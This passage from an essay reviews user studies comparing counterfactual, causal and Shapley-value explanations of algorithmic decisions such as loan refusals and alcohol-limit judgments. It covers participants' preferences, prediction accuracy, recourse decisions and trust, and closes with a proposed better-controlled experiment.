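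The results also varied by subject. For mushrooms, several measures had correlations between −0.38 and −0.64, which the researchers interpret as a preference for fewer and smaller changes. For obesity, correlations of 0.37 to 0.52 suggested a preference for fuller explanations, and for heart disease they found nothing significant. People answered on a scale from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", so these interpretations are right only if the researchers reversed the scores first. With 25 to 30 counterfactuals per subject, they could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or stronger.

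People don't always prefer a counterfactual explanation to a causal one. In *From Facts to Foils*, Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025) showed 17 personal contacts six scenes in which an automated home or office did something puzzling. In one scene, a speaker was on. The causal explanation was that nobody was using the meeting room and the social room was occupied, and the counterfactual was that the speaker would have been off if there had been a meeting. Participants ranked a causal explanation, a counterfactual one and no explanation, and neither type of explanation was clearly the favourite. They tended to prefer causal explanations under time pressure and counterfactuals when they could act on them. They rated the language of the causal explanations much higher (4.24 against 2.94) and the content of the two about equally (3.53 against 3.65).

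The study had 17 participants, so it is at best weak evidence about when to use which explanation. None of these three studies measured whether people understood the system better.

### Whether people predict the system better

*Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) measured understanding with an invented app, SafeLimit, that judges whether someone is over the alcohol limit for driving. The app uses a standard formula with five features: units drunk, weight, drinking time, gender and whether the stomach is full. In the training phase, 127 people guessed the app's answer for 40 cases and saw the right answer after each guess. One group also read a counterfactual, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. Another group read a cause, that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units, and a control group read only that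 he was over the limit. Everyone then predicted the app's answers for 40 new cases without help.

| Explanation | Correct predictions, both phases | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Outcome only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

Participants who saw counterfactuals gave significantly more correct answers than those who saw only the outcome (p = 0.003), but the gain was only about two more correct answers in 40. The causal group did not differ significantly from either of the others. Counterfactuals scored significantly higher than causal explanations on satisfaction and trust, but not significantly higher than the outcome alone. So participants seem to have disliked the causal explanations more than they liked the counterfactuals. This is understandable, since "because he drank 4 units" adds little to a table that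 already lists the 4 units.

People also predicted better when they had to consider categorical features (gender, a full stomach) rather than continuous ones (weight, drinking time), and practice improved their predictions only for categorical features. This happened whichever explanation they read. Most methods for generating counterfactuals treat the two kinds of feature alike.

Choudhury and colleagues describe two later experiments by the same researchers, with over 330 participants, who made better predictions with counterfactuals than with causal explanations or no explanation. But counterfactuals do not always have this advantage over causal explanations. Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, adapted SafeLimit and gave two groups explanations that differed mainly in wording. One group read that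 Zoe would have been over the limit if she had drunk more, and the other that she was under the limit because she drank little. The 177 participants in their first experiment rated the counterfactuals as more helpful, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how accurately they predicted the app's decisions (p = 0.71).

Some participants in that experiment instead used an app with the same underlying logic to judge something unfamiliar, whether a chemical was safe to handle. They got 56% of the predictions right, compared with 66% for alcohol. Familiarity with drinking raised accuracy by ten percentage points, about twice as much as counterfactuals did in Warren and colleagues' study.

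### Counterfactuals and Shapley values compared

*Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (John-Mathews, 2021) comes closest to the case of the refused applicant. John-Mathews asked 400 adults in France to imagine that an algorithm had refused them a loan of €1,500 over 26 months. He divided them into four groups of 100. The first group got no explanation. The second saw a points table showing exactly how a simple model had added up their score. The third got Shapley values explaining a neural network's refusal, and the fourth got two counterfactuals explaining it, one for the amount and one for the duration. Participants rated their own understanding from 1 to 7 and then answered two test questions on each topic.

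| Measure | None | Points table | Shapley values | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I understand the algorithm" | 4.06 | 4.90 | 4.45 | 3.98 |
| Test: which features helped or hurt | 1.06 | 1.36 | 1.52 | 1.16 |
| "I know how to change my request" | 3.97 | 4.84 | 4.46 | 4.86 |
| Test: what to change | 0.49 | 1.36 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| "I can predict other decisions" | 3.93 | 5.02 | 4.31 | 4.36 |
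| Test: other decisions | 0.78 | 1.22 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

Shapley values helped people see which features had counted for or against them. People who saw these values also felt significantly more able to change the outcome, but they did hardly any better on the test than people given no explanation. This fits Kumar and colleagues' objection that a feature's share of the credit doesn't show what changing that feature would do.

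Counterfactuals, by contrast, doubled people's scores on questions about what to change, but people still got only about half of these questions right even when the explanation had given them both thresholds. One answer was counterintuitive because asking for a larger loan improved the chances of approval.

The most worrying result is the 0.56. People given counterfactuals predicted other decisions worse than people given no explanation (p = 0.02). John-Mathews suggests that counterfactuals draw attention to the features they mention and away from the rest, which would let a company hide things while appearing open. The test questions were about property and past loans, which the counterfactuals had left out. But the result comes from one of 18 comparisons with the no-explanation group, so a p-value of 0.02 could easily arise by chance. Someone should repeat the experiment before a regulator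 relies on it.

The kind of feature-based explanation also matters. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), users predicted a model's decisions better with LIME than with SHAP, and found SHAP easier to understand when the model was more confident. So comparing counterfactuals with one kind of feature score doesn't show how they would compare with another.

### Whether people decide better

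People often predict a program's output only to help them make a decision. In their second experiment, Celar and Byrne asked 173 people to imagine that the cases were about them, and to decide whether they would drive or handle the chemical. This time, people who had read counterfactuals made slightly better decisions, meaning that they agreed more often with the app, which was always right.

Within that average, counterfactuals were better when the true answer was good news, such as being under the limit, and causal explanations were better when it was bad news. Celar and Byrne suggest that an explanation has more force when it mentions the bad outcome. A counterfactual does that when the real outcome was good ("you would have been over the limit if..."), and a causal explanation does it when the real outcome was bad. A refused loan is bad news, so this experiment gives no reason to expect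 a counterfactual to help the applicant more than a causal explanation.

Upadhyay and colleagues tested recourse directly. Their participants acted as career counsellors to students whom an algorithm had rejected for an internship, and chose which courses each student should take before reapplying. The rejection letter contained either a counterfactual or "reason codes", a list of the features that had counted most. The counsellors also had a timetable, which was not an input to the algorithm. The courses that the counterfactual pointed to suited this timetable in some cases and delayed the student in others.

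Letters with a counterfactual and letters with reason codes led to acceptance about equally often. When the timetable was awkward, students whose counsellors had a counterfactual were accepted later than those whose counsellors had reason codes. The counsellors' comments suggest this was because most of those with counterfactuals concentrated on getting the student accepted, while those with reason codes more often considered speed as well. Adding the size of each feature's influence to the reason codes brought no significant improvement. Showing two counterfactuals led to more acceptances than reason codes did, but those acceptances still came later when the timetable was awkward.

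Upadhyay and colleagues built the awkward timetable to expose this weakness, so the experiment shows that it can happen but not how often. But real applicants nearly always have circumstances that a bank doesn't know about. The counsellors also liked reason codes least in all three experiments, so a company that chose its explanations by customer survey would have dropped a format that worked at least as well as a single counterfactual.

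### Whether people trust the right decisions

A higher trust score is good only if the trust is warranted. Warren and colleagues used a questionnaire to measure how much people trusted SafeLimit, which always applied its formula correctly, so the results couldn't show whether anyone would have noticed a mistake. In an earlier experiment that Warren and colleagues describe, people used a simulated app for diabetics. Those who read contrastive rules thought they understood the app better than those who read no explanation, but they were no better at predicting what it would do. They also tended to follow the app's advice when the advice was wrong.

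In Celar and Byrne's last two experiments, an app gave the wrong answer every time, along with a matching explanation. People rated these explanations as less helpful for alcohol than for chemicals, and their answers agreed with the app's less often. They evidently knew enough about drinking to reject some of the app's wrong answers. They had nothing to check the explanations about chemicals against, and people are most likely to need an AI system's help with unfamiliar subjects. An app that is always wrong is unrealistic, though, and people may be worse at spotting occasional errors.

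People's ratings and their performance also came apart in the studies of the StarCraft II agent and the driving videos.

### How far to believe these studies

Small samples are a fair objection to the preference studies, which had 17 and 20 participants. The objection applies less to the accuracy experiments, because both Warren and colleagues and Celar and Byrne calculated beforehand how many people they needed to detect a medium-sized effect. Their null results are decent evidence against a large benefit from counterfactual wording, but they don't rule out a small one.

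Most participants were paid online workers with nothing at stake. Someone who needed the loan would presumably read the refusal letter more carefully. The researchers excluded people who failed attention checks, and John-Mathews matched his groups to the French population by age and gender, but neither step gives participants a reason to care about an imaginary refusal. It isn't obvious which way this biases the results, because motivated people might get more out of an explanation or might work out the rule without one.

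The tasks were also simple, with five or six features in most of the loan and alcohol studies. One reason to use simple tasks is that researchers need to know the right answer to score participants' answers. But tasks this simple are better for comparing explanations than for estimating how much any of them would help with a model that has hundreds of features.

The weak baselines are the most serious problem. Beating a bare statement of the outcome shows only that some extra information is better than none. When counterfactuals were compared with causal explanations that had nearly the same content, their advantage in prediction disappeared, and John-Mathews's points table did better than counterfactuals on all three tests. Defenders of counterfactuals argue that a bank may not be able to show people a points table, because its model is too complex or because applicants would game it. The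 complexity argument is weaker in John-Mathews's case, because the simple model was about as accurate as the neural network.

### How to test the contrast itself

Unlike "because he drank 4 units", a counterfactual such as "3 units instead of 4" contains a second number, mentions the opposite outcome and suggests an action. Any of these differences could explain a benefit, even without the contrast. Celar and Byrne removed the numbers, but they had no group without explanations, so they couldn't tell whether either wording helped.

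A better experiment would keep the information the same. Suppose a bank offers small and large loans, and refuses an applicant who earns £30,000. She wants to know why she didn't get the small loan, which requires £45,000. Researchers could randomly assign people in her position to one of five groups:

1. The decision only.
2. The fact: her income is £30,000.
3. The fact and the threshold: her income is £30,000, and the small loan requires £45,000.
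4. The counterfactual: with £45,000, she would have got the small loan.
5. A counterfactual for the wrong foil: with £70,000, she would have got the large loan.

Groups 3 and 4 have the same facts, so if group 4 did better, the contrastive wording would be helping. If group 4 did better than group 5, the match between the explanation and her question would matter, as Lipton's and Miller's accounts imply. Group 5 should answer test questions about both loans, because otherwise it might score lower only because it was tested on facts it never saw.

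Researchers would need to measure all four outcomes in the same people, include approvals as well as refusals, and make the program wrong in some cases. They could also ask what people now believe about the causes of events outside the program, as Tešić and Hahn (2022) did in two experiments with 364 people.

Each group would need about 315 people to have a 90% chance of detecting a real difference of the size Warren and colleagues found. Their counterfactual and causal groups had about 42 people each and differed by 2.2 percentage points, with a spread between individuals of 8 to 9 points. A real lender could recruit enough people from its own refused applicants, and could also see who reapplied and got the loan.
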